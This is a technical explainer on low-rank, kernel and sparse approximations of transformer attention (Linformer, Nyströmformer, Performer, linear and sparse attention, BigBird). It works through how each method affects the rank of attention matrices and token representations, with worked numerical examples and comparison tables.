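# Low-rank, kernel and sparse approximations of transformer attention, and their effect on the rank of token representations

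## Attention, its cost, and what rank measures

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, usually text, and almost every large language model is one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. A transformer represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a vector of d numbers. A text of n tokens becomes an n × d matrix X of token representations, with one row per token. Each layer in a stack then rewrites this matrix in turn. The 2017 base model had d = 512 and six layers in the part that reads the source sentence.

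Most of the computation in a layer treats each token separately. Self-attention is the step in which tokens exchange information, and it works by averaging. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key is a score for how much token i should draw on token j. The softmax function turns the scores in each row into weights: it exponentiates them and divides by their sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. Token i's output is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V,

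$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = PV, \qquad P = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

P is the attention matrix, an n by n table of weights, and d_k is the number of components in each query and key. If these components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d_k, and dividing it by √d_k brings the variance back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradient is almost zero.

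A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices and its own P. The 2017 model had eight heads of width 64. It concatenated their outputs and multiplied the result by another learned matrix. Models that generate text from left to right also need a mask, which limits the tokens each token can attend to. The usual causal mask sets the scores of all tokens after the current one to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

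A transformer layer combines attention with three other components. A skip connection adds the input of a step to its output, so the result retains the old representation along with the new. The feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms each token separately, using two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. LayerNorm rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and variance.

### The quadratic cost

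For a text of n tokens, the attention matrix has n² entries, so doubling the length of the text quadruples their number. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that a self-attention layer takes on the order of n²·d operations, where d is the dimension of the token vectors, while a recurrent layer, which reads tokens one at a time, takes n·d². This favored self-attention in translation, where n was usually smaller than d, but the comparison is less favorable for long documents. With a context of 131,072 tokens, the attention matrix of a single head has about 17 billion entries. Singh (2026) notes in *Not All Attention Is Equal* that at this length the quadratic part can dominate the computation needed to run a model, though how much depends on the rest of the architecture.

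Q, K, V and the output hold only n·d numbers each, so an algorithm that never wrote out P might in principle run in time proportional to n. In *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a method that takes about n^(2−1/d) steps when the head width d is a fixed constant. For a width of 64 the exponent is 1.98, so the method saves little. Assuming the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard it is to satisfy logical formulas, they also proved that once the width grows with n, even extremely slowly, no algorithm can beat n² by a fixed power while keeping the error very small.

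OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on his blog Computational Complexity, that results derived from it may still be true. The lower bounds for attention still have support because, according to *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026), they hold directly under a weaker assumption. This assumption is that no algorithm can find a perpendicular pair of vectors, one from each of two large sets, much faster than by checking every pair.

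Alman and Song showed in 2023 that an algorithm can approximate attention in nearly linear time if the entries of the queries and keys stay well below the square root of log n and the head width is about log n. Such small entries make the weights in each row nearly equal, so attention takes the least computation to approximate when it is closest to plain averaging.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) speeds up attention without approximating it. Dao, Fu and colleagues observed that a graphics processor often spends more time moving the attention matrix in and out of its main memory than doing arithmetic on it. Their algorithm loads queries, keys and values in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory, computes the scores for one block, and adds the result to a running output. Because the softmax denominator sums over a whole row, the algorithm keeps two numbers per row,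 the largest score so far and the running sum, and rescales the earlier partial output whenever a new block changes them. After the last block, the output equals PV, and the full matrix has never been stored in main memory.

The number of operations in FlashAttention still grows as n²·d, but the extra memory grows only as n. On OpenAI's medium-sized GPT-2 language model with 1,024 tokens, it did more arithmetic than the standard method (75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion) because it recomputes parts of the matrix during training. But it moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) increased average throughput by 7.3 percent over the fourth version of FlashAttention on a recent Nvidia chip. Unlike low-rank, kernel and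 sparse methods, all these versions leave the attention weights unchanged apart from rounding, so switching to FlashAttention cannot change the rank of anything.

### Two matrices, two ranks

In discussions of those methods, "rank" can refer to the rank of either the attention matrix P of a single head in a single layer or the matrix of token representations after many layers. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) draws this distinction. Earlier studies had examined the rank of individual attention matrices, whereas this paper analyzes when the output of an entire network approaches rank one.

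The rank of the attention matrix P is only loosely connected to the rank of the token representations. A layer with only a single attention head computes PXW, where W combines the value and output weights. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any factor, so if P has rank 10, the new token representations have rank at most 10. A skip connection removes this limit, since X + PXW can have full rank whatever the rank of P. Using several heads also raises the limit. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that each head can fill only as many dimensions as it is wide, while the sum over all heads can in principle fill the whole space. Conversely, an attention matrix of full rank can still make tokens nearly identical within a few layers.

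### Four ways to measure

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows. It equals the number of non-zero singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. Exact rank counts a direction with a singular value of one billionth just like the largest one. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore set it aside as uninformative, because the random matrices they study almost surely have full rank. They use the stable rank instead:

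$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Wang and colleagues use the effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007. It scales the singular values to sum to one and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{erank}(M) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

For a matrix with r equal singular values and the rest zero, both formulas give r. They differ when one value is much larger than the others. The stable rank squares the singular values, so the small ones add almost nothing to it, while the effective rank gives them much more weight.

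Token spread measures something else, namely how far the tokens are from being identical. Dong and colleagues call it the residual:

$$\text{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top, \quad \text{with } x \text{ chosen to minimise } \lVert X - \mathbf{1}x^\top \rVert.$$

Here **1** is a column of ones, so **1**xᵀ is a matrix in which every row is the same vector x. The token spread is the size of the residual. Dong and colleagues measure that size with a combination of row and column sums. With the more familiar Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the best x is the mean of the tokens. The spread doubles when all the vectors double in length, so dividing it by the size of X usually gives a more informative measure.

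Low rank and low spread are different conditions. Identical tokens form a matrix of rank one, but so do the tokens (1, 2) and (3, 6), which are far apart. Adding the same very long vector to every token pushes the stable rank towards one without changing the spread.

Measured rank also depends on how the data are prepared. Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank of about 60 percent of the available dimensions for attention outputs, and about 90 percent for MLP outputs and for the residual stream, the running representation that skip connections carry from layer to layer. The pattern held across GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. But they pooled ten million vectors for each measurement and subtracted the mean first, so their figures describe how many directions a model uses across a large body of text and don't show whether the tokens within one text resemble each other.

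A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. Take four tokens, and let the attention matrix be 0.9 times uniform averaging plus 0.1 times the identity:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.325 & 0.225 & 0.225 & 0.225 \\ 0.225 & 0.325 & 0.225 & 0.225 \\ 0.225 & 0.225 & 0.325 & 0.225 \\ 0.225 & 0.225 & 0.225 & 0.325 \end{pmatrix}$$

The attention matrix A has singular values 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. All four are nonzero, so its exact rank is 4. Its stable rank is (1 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01)/1 = 1.03. Dividing the singular values by their sum gives 0.769 and three values of 0.077. These have entropy 0.794, so the effective rank is exp(0.794), or about 2.2. If the tokens start as four perpendicular unit vectors, so that X is the identity, and the value weights are left out, the token representations are A after one layer and A² after a second layer with the same attention weights.

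| Measure | At the start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stable rank | 4 | 1.03 | 1.0003 |
| Effective rank | 4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Token spread (Frobenius) | 1.73 | 0.173 | 0.0173 |

The exact rank stays at 4 however many layers follow, because one could in principle undo the averaging and recover the original tokens. But by about the third layer, the tokens are practically identical. A claim that a method "lowers the rank" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the measure of rank and which of the two matrices it describes.

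### Why repeated averaging makes tokens alike

An average lies between the smallest and the largest of the numbers that go into it. If each of the four tokens holds a single number, say 8, 4, 0 and 4, then one multiplication by A gives 4.4, 4, 3.6 and 4, and the next gives 4.04, 4, 3.96 and 4. The range can never widen, and it shrinks whenever the tokens all draw on some common source. (The value weights complicate this a little: they apply the same matrix to every token, and can enlarge or reduce whatever differences remain.)

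The eigenvalues of P determine how fast differences between tokens shrink. An eigenvector of P is a vector that P only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The vector of all ones is always an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, because averaging identical tokens changes nothing. Differences between tokens depend on the remaining eigenvectors, and the slowest to shrink do so at a rate set by the second eigenvalue, λ₂, the largest in absolute value after the leading 1. If every layer applies the same P, the token spread after L layers is roughly proportional to |λ₂|^L. For A, the second eigenvalue is 0.1, so three layers reduce the spread a thousandfold. The same reduction takes ten layers when the eigenvalue is 0.5 and 66 when it is 0.9.

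The rank does not necessarily determine this speed. Suppose a mask splits the four tokens into two pairs, and each token averages equally over itself and its partner. The attention matrix now has exact rank 2, half that of A, yet its second eigenvalue is 1. The first layer changes the numbers 8, 4, 0 and 4 to 6, 6, 2 and 2, and later layers leave them unchanged, so the two pairs never merge.

The formula is only a guide, because in a real network P differs from layer to layer, and the second eigenvalue of a product of matrices is generally not the product of their second eigenvalues. The attention weights also depend on the tokens. As tokens grow more alike, their scores even out and P moves closer to uniform averaging. Dong and colleagues used this feedback to prove that, without skip connections or MLPs, attention can make token representations collapse far faster than any fixed rate. For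 random weights and perpendicular input tokens, Nait Saada and colleagues proved that the second eigenvalue is at most of the order of 1/√n, so a text a hundred times longer lowers the bound tenfold. Their theorem covers networks before training, and training can change the weights greatly.

In 2021 Dong and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that token representations probably collapse to rank one even sooner in transformers that replace the attention matrix with a low-rank or kernel approximation, because the approximation itself has low rank. They expected a slower collapse in transformers that compute only some entries of the matrix, for instance in random patterns, because randomness tends to raise the rank of the output.

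## How low-rank and kernel approximations work

Low-rank and kernel methods reduce computation by changing the order of multiplication. Suppose the n by n attention matrix P equals UW, where U is n by r and W is r by n, and let V be the n by d matrix of values. Computing (UW)V forms all n² entries of P before applying them to the values. Computing U(WV) gives the same result without forming P, and the number of operations grows as n·r·d instead of n²·d. UW also has rank at most r, so a smaller r lowers both the number of operations and the maximum rank of P.

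Capping the rank of the attention matrix P lowers the maximum rank of a head's output only if the cap is below the head width. The value matrix V has as many columns as the head width, so with a head width of 64, the output PV has rank at most 64 even under full attention. Replacing P with a matrix of rank 256 leaves this limit unchanged.

Softmax attention takes a true average because the entries in each row of P are non-negative and sum to one. An approximation can also lose one or both of these properties, and the argument that averaging never widens the range of the tokens depends on both.

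### Linformer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Linformer*, shorten the lists of keys and values before computing any scores. Two learned matrices E and F, each with k rows and n columns, turn the n keys into k mixtures of keys and the n values into k mixtures of values. Each token then attends to the mixtures:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q(EK)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) FV.$$

The softmax produces an n × k matrix P̄, so for a fixed head width, time and memory grow as n·k. The matrix P̄F acts on the original values and has rank at most k.

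Each row of P̄ is non-negative and sums to one, but F is unconstrained. Negative entries in F can produce negative weights, and the rows of P̄F are guaranteed to sum to one only if every row of F sums to one. Mean pooling, which Wang, Li and colleagues mention as an alternative to a learned projection, would make the weights non-negative and each row sum to one. With 4,096 tokens and k = 256, it would replace each block of 16 neighboring keys with their mean, and do the same for the values.

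Linformer fits poorly with a causal mask because a projected key can mix tokens from the whole text. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) points out that past and future tokens are hard to keep apart once the projection has combined them.

To justify Linformer, Wang, Li and colleagues computed the singular values of attention matrices in RoBERTa, a language model that reads text in both directions. They used texts of 512 tokens and averaged the results over 10,000 sentences. A few large values made up most of the total, especially in the higher layers. They then trained Linformers from scratch, which predicted hidden words almost as well as a standard transformer with k = 128 for 512 tokens or k = 256 for 1,024 tokens. With k fixed at 256, performance stayed about the same up to 4,096 tokens.

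The theorem named "self-attention is low rank" shows that for any vector of values w, some matrix of rank about log n gives nearly the same result as the attention matrix P when applied to w. The proof uses a random projection and no property of the softmax. The same statement is true of every matrix, including the identity, whose rank is n, because the low-rank matrix can depend on w. For one known w, even a matrix of rank one is enough. The measured singular values are therefore better evidence that P is close to low rank.

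### Nyströmformer

Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Nyströmformer*, adapted the Nyström method, which reconstructs a large matrix from a few of its columns and rows. A direct application would save nothing, because the softmax divides each entry by a sum over its whole row, so even one column of P requires all n² scores. Nyströmformer therefore picks m representative queries and keys, called landmarks, before the softmax. It cuts the sequence into m equal segments and averages the queries and the keys in each. With Q̃ and K̃ for the landmarks,

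$$\hat P = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\tilde K^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\left[\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q\tilde K^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\right]^{+}\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\tilde QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

The left factor describes how each token attends to the landmark keys, and the right factor describes how each landmark query attends to all the keys. The middle factor corrects for overlap between landmarks. It is a pseudoinverse, which exists even for matrices that have no ordinary inverse, and about six rounds of matrix multiplication approximate it well enough. The rank of P̂ is at most m, and the amount of computation grows linearly with n for a fixed m. Xiong and colleagues found that 64 landmarks were often sufficient. To help training, they also add a short convolution of the values to the output, and the rank limit of m does not apply to that term.

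The rows of P̂ sum to one if the middle table has an exact inverse, because the rows of all three softmax tables sum to one. The weights can still be negative. Suppose two landmark queries attend to the two landmark keys with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The inverse of this table has entries 1.125 on the diagonal and −0.125 off it. If a token gives the landmark keys weights of 0.95 and 0.05, slightly more extreme than either landmark query, multiplying by the inverse turns these into 1.0625 and −0.0625. If the landmark queries attend to another key with weights 0.02 and 0.5, the token's weight for that key is 1.0625 × 0.02 − 0.0625 × 0.5 = −0.01. Because the method can extrapolate beyond its landmarks in this way, the output can fall outside the range of the values.

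*WildCat* (Schröder and Mackey, 2026), a newer Nyström method, avoids the problem with the row sums by approximating the exponentiated scores and normalizing afterward. It selects r of the actual keys at random, favoring those that the keys already chosen reconstruct worst, and then computes the best weights for them. Finally, it clips each output to the range of the values, because exact attention outputs are weighted averages of the values and always stay within that range. Clipping is nonlinear and can raise the rank, so the rank is guaranteed to be at most r only before this step.

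### The Linear Transformer

Kernel attention gives up the exponential. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, apply a feature map φ that turns each query and key into a vector of C numbers, and use the dot product of these feature vectors in place of the exponentiated score. The output for token i is then

$$\frac{\sum_j \phi(q_i)^\top\phi(k_j)\,v_j^\top}{\sum_j \phi(q_i)^\top\phi(k_j)} = \frac{\phi(q_i)^\top\left[\sum_j \phi(k_j)\,v_j^\top\right]}{\phi(q_i)^\top\left[\sum_j \phi(k_j)\right]}.$$

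The sums in square brackets do not depend on i, so the layer computes them once and reuses them for every token. The whole computation takes on the order of n·C·d operations. The attention matrix is φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ with each row divided by its sum. This division does not change the rank, so its rank is at most C.

Their experiments used the feature map elu(x) + 1, applied to each component, which equals x + 1 for positive x and eˣ for negative x. All features are therefore positive, and each row of the attention matrix has non-negative entries that sum to one. The number of features equals the head width. The cap on rank is tightest with a single feature. φ(qᵢ) then cancels from the fraction, so every token receives the same average, and one layer without a skip connection makes all tokens identical.

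No finite feature map reproduces the softmax exactly, because the exponential corresponds to infinitely many features. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 has an exact map with d² features, where d is the head width, which raises the cap on rank considerably. Katharopoulos and colleagues note that this saves computation only when the text has more than d² tokens, or 4,096 for a head width of 64.

With a causal mask, the sums run only up to the current token, and the layer can update them one token at a time:

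$$S_i = S_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)\,v_i^\top, \qquad z_i = z_{i-1} + \phi(k_i), \qquad \text{output}_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)^\top S_i}{\phi(q_i)^\top z_i}.$$

This makes the layer a recurrent network with a state of fixed size. When generating text, a softmax head of width 64 must store all past keys and values, which total 524,288 numbers after 4,096 tokens. The kernel version stores a 64 by 64 matrix S and a vector z of length 64, which total 4,160 numbers. Katharopoulos and colleagues measured generation up to 4,000 times faster than with softmax attention on very long sequences.

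The causal mask used in text generation also removes the cap on the rank of the whole matrix. It sets every entry of φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ above the diagonal to zero and leaves the diagonal entries positive. A triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal is invertible, so the masked attention matrix has exact rank n however few features there are. The cap remains only on certain blocks. The block that describes how tokens after position t draw on tokens up to t has rank at most C, because everything the later tokens receive from the earlier ones passes through the state.

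### Performer

Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, return to the softmax and approximate it with random features. Their method depends on an identity. If ω is a random vector whose d components are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$e^{q^\top k} = \mathbb{E}_\omega\!\left[e^{\omega^\top q - \lVert q\rVert^2/2}\; e^{\omega^\top k - \lVert k\rVert^2/2}\right],$$

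where q and k already include the scaling by √d_k. The proof takes one line. For any fixed vector z, the mean of exp(ωᵀz) is exp(‖z‖²/2). With z = q + k, the exponent ‖q + k‖²/2 equals ‖q‖²/2 + ‖k‖²/2 + qᵀk, and subtracting the two squared terms leaves qᵀk.

Performer draws m such vectors and uses the m exponentials, divided by √m, as the features of a query or key. The dot product of a query's features and a key's features is the mean of m random samples, each with expected value exp(qᵀk), so it is an unbiased estimate of exp(qᵀk). Dividing by the row sum, which is also an estimate, introduces a small bias. The remaining computation is the same as in the Linear Transformer and takes on the order of n·m·d operations. The rows of the estimated attention matrix are non-negative and sum to one. Choromanski and colleagues describe Performer as an estimator of full-rank attention that does not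 assume low rank. That description holds for the matrix being estimated, but without a causal mask each estimate still has rank at most m.

An older method builds the features from sines and cosines. It is also unbiased, but its features can be negative, and its error is largest for weights near zero, which are the most common. Row sums can therefore be negative, which makes training unstable or causes it to fail. With positive features, the error approaches zero as the weight does.

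Large attention weights remain difficult to estimate accurately. According to the variance formula in the paper, the typical relative error of one exponentiated score is √((exp(‖q + k‖²) − 1)/m), where m is the number of features and the random vectors are drawn independently. With 256 features and an identical query and key, the error is about 46 percent if their score is 1 and about 560 percent if it is 2.25. Drawing the random vectors at right angles to one another reduces the error somewhat. Choromanski and colleagues also proved, for sine and cosine features, that the number needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the length of the text but grows exponentially with the squared length of the query and key vectors.

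Small errors can also build up over many layers. When Choromanski and colleagues copied the weights of a trained transformer into a Performer, its accuracy at predicting words started at only 0.07 but recovered after brief further training.

### The four methods on one budget

The last column of the table gives the size of what each method computes instead of the n by n attention matrix. These sizes are for a single head of width 64 and a text of n = 4,096 tokens, without a causal mask.

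| Method | Time grows as | Cap on rank | Rows non-negative | Rows sum to one | Size for 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | n²·d | n | Yes | Yes | 16.8 million scores |
| Linformer, k = 256 | n·k·d | 256 | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | 1.05 million scores |
| Nyströmformer, m = 64 | n·m·(m + d) | 64 | No | Yes, if the inverse is exact | 0.53 million weights in three tables |
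| Linear Transformer, C = 64 | n·C·d | 64 | Yes | Yes | 64 by 64 state |
| Performer, m = 256 | n·m·d | 256 | Yes | Yes | 256 by 64 state |

The kernel methods must also compute a feature vector for every query and key, so the size of their state understates how much they compute. Counting multiplications gives a fairer comparison. Full attention needs about 2.1 billion, half for the scores and half for the weighted sums. Linformer needs 270 million, including the two projections, and the Linear Transformer needs about 34 million.

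Measured savings can be smaller. Xiong and colleagues tested attention over 4,096 tokens on an older Nvidia graphics card. Standard attention took 32.9 milliseconds and used 2,620 megabytes of memory, Linformer took 5.3 milliseconds and 366 megabytes, and Nyströmformer with 64 landmarks took 5.9 milliseconds and 229 megabytes.

### When a low-rank approximation can be accurate

The score matrix QKᵀ has rank at most d, since Q and K have only d columns. But the softmax exponentiates each score separately, which can raise the rank to n, the number of tokens. How far it rises depends largely on the size of the scores. Applying a polynomial of degree g to each score gives a matrix of rank at most $\binom{d+g}{g}$. With d = 64, this bound is 2,145 for degree 2 and 47,905 for degree 3, so for 4,096 tokens the degree 3 bound doesn't limit the rank. For small scores, the degree 2 polynomial 1 + s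 + s²/2 is close to eˢ. It stays within about 3 percent for scores between −0.5 and 0.5, but for a score of 3 it gives 8.5 instead of 20.1.

Alman and Song's theorem about queries and keys with small entries builds on such polynomials. *Towards Infinite-Long Prefix in Transformer* (2024) restates their definition of the approximation, which requires every entry to lie within a small fraction ε of the true one. The theorem assumes that query and key entries are below a bound B, which is well below the square root of log n. Alman and Song divide the dot products by d, so every score is below B², and so well below log n. For one token to hold half of a row, its score must exceed all the others by about log n, which is 8.3 for 4,096 tokens. So under this condition, no token can hold a fixed share of any row once the text is long enough.

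Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, studied the boundary case, where the entries are of order √(log n) and the head width is of order log n. If all values lie between 0 and 1, always answering ½ gives an error of at most ½. Assuming the strong exponential time hypothesis, they proved that no algorithm running in time n^(2−ε), for any fixed ε > 0, can guarantee a smaller error on every input.

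The proof builds on a 2018 theorem by Rubinstein about finding nearly closest pairs of vectors, which rests on the same hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's remark about results derived from that hypothesis therefore applies here too, so the statement may be true, but this proof alone does not settle it. The result also concerns only the running time on the worst input. A good low-rank approximation might exist but be slow to find, and trained networks may rarely produce the worst inputs.

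Sui, Zhang and Tang (2026), in *Intrinsic Interaction Geometry Controls the Low-Rank Complexity of Softmax Attention*, study how much rank an accurate approximation needs, rather than its running time. They define the required rank as the smallest rank of any matrix B for which the absolute differences between B and the attention matrix sum to at most ε in each row. Such a B reproduces the output to within ε for all values of size at most 1. Unlike the Linformer theorem, this definition does not let B depend on the values.

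One of their constructions shows that attention can require full rank even when the scores have very low rank. It places n tokens at the points 1 to n on a line, and the score of token i for token j falls with the square of the distance between them. Without the terms that depend only on i or only on j, the score is a multiple of i·j, and the table of these scores has rank one. If the scores fall steeply enough, each token gives about 84 percent of its weight to itself and 8 percent to each neighbor. The attention matrix is then so close to the identity that every matrix within ε = 0.25 of it is invertible, so any approximation that accurate must have rank n.

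What makes the rank high in this example is that the tokens are spread so far along the line. Sui and colleagues express this as a general bound:

$$\text{required rank} \le \min\left\{n,\; C_r\left(1 + \frac{\kappa}{(\varepsilon-\tau)^2}\right)^{r/2}\right\}.$$

Here r is the number of directions kept in a simplified version of the scores, and τ, which must be smaller than ε, bounds the error that the simplification causes in the weights. κ measures how widely the queries and keys are spread. It is the radius of the smallest ball containing the queries times the radius of the smallest ball containing the keys, in the coordinates that minimize this product. Few directions and a narrow spread allow a low rank. Higher-dimensional versions of the line example show that the exponent r/2 cannot be improved in general. The constant C_r is unknown, so the formula cannot predict the rank for a given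 head.

Sui and colleagues measured the required rank in trained models by constructing approximations and checking their error. They compared 128 by 128 blocks of weights at ε = 0.25. In the median case, a rank of about 18 to 22 was enough for the language model BERT and two image models, and a rank of five or six was enough for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. The figures for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 exclude heads that attend mostly to nearby tokens, which resemble the line example and may need a higher rank. Many trained heads therefore seem to allow a low-rank approximation, though only a rough one, since an error of 0.25 is large. This is an observation about particular models, and Sui and colleagues have not tested whether κ explains it.

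The number of features that kernel attention needs also differs between layers of the same model. Nishikawa, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Degrees of Freedom for Linear Attention*, estimate this number by counting, roughly, the eigenvalues of the exponential kernel that exceed a chosen tolerance on the inputs a layer receives. It varied substantially across layers in GPT-2 and Pythia-1B, so a single cap for the whole network is too small for some layers and larger than necessary for others. When a few sharp weights make low-rank approximation difficult, mixed methods such as the one in *ELSAA* (Heidari, Rahimi and Moon, 2026) compute those weights exactly and use a low-rank approximation only for the diffuse remainder.

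### Gated and delta-rule updates

Many recent models with kernel attention do not try to approximate the softmax at all. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, describe the simplest version, which uses plain dot products and drops the division by the row sum:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t.$$

The weight that token t gives to an earlier token j is now the dot product of q_t and k_j. It can be negative, and the weights in a row need not sum to one. Such a layer no longer averages, so the argument that averaging makes tokens alike does not directly apply.

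This update can only add to the state. If two tokens have the same key, a query for that key returns the sum of their values, and the state cannot replace the old value with the new one. DeltaNet changes the update to

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\left(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t\right)k_t^\top.$$

The product S_{t−1}k_t is the value that the state currently returns for the new key. DeltaNet compares it with the new value v_t and writes only the difference, multiplied by a step size β_t. For a key of length 1, β_t = 1 replaces the old value completely, and β_t = 0.5 moves it halfway to the new one. The state still returns the same values for keys perpendicular to k_t.

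Gated DeltaNet adds a decay that shrinks all the older contents of the state by a factor that depends on the current token, while the delta rule erases only what belongs to one key. If this factor were always 0.99, an entry would keep about 37 percent of its strength after 100 tokens, apart from what the delta rule had overwritten.

The rank of the state cannot exceed the number of tokens read so far, the width of the keys, or the width of the values. Nazari and Rusch found that trained models use much less rank than these limits allow, and that they could often remove half of the key dimensions with only a modest loss in language modeling performance. Purely recurrent models also had trouble retrieving details from far back in a long text. The hybrid Qwen3.5, in which most layers use linear attention and a few use softmax, could still retrieve such details, possibly because its softmax layers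 can attend directly to every earlier token.

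## How sparse and random attention patterns work

Sparse attention computes only some entries of the attention matrix and sets the rest to zero. The softmax runs over the tokens that the mask allows, so a sparse layer still takes a weighted average, but over fewer tokens.

### Masks as graphs

A mask defines a directed graph with a node for every token and an arrow from token j to token i whenever i may attend to j. Information travels along the arrows, and each arrow takes one layer, so the number of arrows in the shortest path from j to i is the fewest layers in which j can influence i.

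*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound on the speed of rank collapse that loosens as the radius of the attention mask grows. In the paper, a token is a center node if paths lead from it to every other token. The radius is the number of layers the best-placed center node needs to reach the token farthest from it. The diameter is the largest number of layers any token needs to reach any other. Full attention has a radius and a diameter of 1. The causal mask also has radius 1, because every token may attend to the first one, but it has no finite diameter, because later tokens never influence earlier ones. If attention always runs in both directions, the diameter is at most twice the radius, because any two tokens can communicate through the center.

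An expander is a graph in which each node has few links, but every group of up to half the nodes has many links to the rest. A short path therefore connects any two nodes. Random graphs are usually expanders. Suppose each of 4,096 tokens attends to itself and three random others. A token can draw on at most 4 tokens after one layer, 16 after two and 4,096 after six. Reaching all of them therefore takes at least six layers, plus a few more because some links lead to the same tokens. If each token instead attends to the two nearest tokens on each side, information needs 2,048 layers to travel from one end of the text to the other.

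### Strides, windows and global tokens

In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, Child, Gray and colleagues (2019) trained a 128-layer network with full attention on small images and found that most of its layers gave nearly all their weight to a few positions. In their Sparse Transformer, each head attends only to a small set of positions fixed in advance. In the strided pattern, one head attends to the previous l tokens and another to every l-th earlier token, with l close to √n for a sequence of n tokens. For 4,096 tokens, l is 64, so each head computes at most about 64 scores per token. The total computation grows as n^1.5·d.

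Two layers of the strided pattern connect every token to all earlier ones. With a stride of 16, token 24 can attend to token 10 in the local step, and token 200 can then attend to token 24, which is eleven strides back. The pattern suits images, where the stride can match the length of a row. Text has no such period, and Child and colleagues found that a network using the strided pattern on text could fail to route information properly. For text they used a "fixed" pattern, which divides the sequence into blocks. One head attends within the current block, and another attends to the last few positions of every earlier block, which serve as summaries.

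*Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) gives each token a sliding window of w tokens, half on each side, so computation grows as n·w·d. For 4,096 tokens and a window of 512, each head computes about 2.1 million scores, compared with 16.8 million for full attention. Information moves at most 256 positions per layer, so this mask has a radius of 8 and a diameter of 16.

Longformer also has a few global tokens, which attend to every token and receive attention from every token. In classification, the global token is the special token at the start of the text, whose final vector represents the whole document. In question answering, every question token is global. A single global token cuts the radius from 8 to 1 and the diameter from 16 to 2, while adding only about 2n scores.

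Some heads can use a dilated window, which skips positions at regular intervals and so reaches further for the same number of scores. In a test on predicting text character by character, dilating two heads lowered the error from 1.21 to 1.20 bits per character. The order of the window sizes mattered a little more. Windows that grew from 32 tokens at the bottom of the network to 512 at the top gave 1.21 bits, and the reverse order gave 1.24. Sliding windows are now common in large language models. *GatedFWA* (Liu, Bai and Bouganis, 2025) calls them an industry standard and cites OpenAI's GPT-OSS as an example.

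### BigBird and random links

*Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) lets each query attend to a window of w nearby tokens, g global tokens and r randomly chosen tokens. The random links do not depend on the text, and the computation for n tokens of dimension d grows as n·(w + r + g)·d. Zaheer and colleagues chose random links because random graphs are expanders. The second eigenvalue of such a graph is much smaller than the first, so information spreads quickly between any two tokens. The same property also makes repeated averaging converge quickly.

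"Big Bird: Transformers for Longer Sequences" compares parts of BigBird's attention pattern, without global tokens, on texts of 512 tokens. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, full attention scored 88.5, random links alone 83.0, and a window alone 76.4. Random links and a window together scored 85.1, still below full attention, which is one reason BigBird also has global tokens.

BigBird's universality theorem states that transformers with its attention mask can approximate any continuous function from sequences of n vectors to sequences of n vectors on a bounded domain, with arbitrarily small average error. The theorem requires only that the mask contain a star, in which every token attends to itself and to one global token, and the global token attends to all the others. It therefore also holds for BigBird without its random links.

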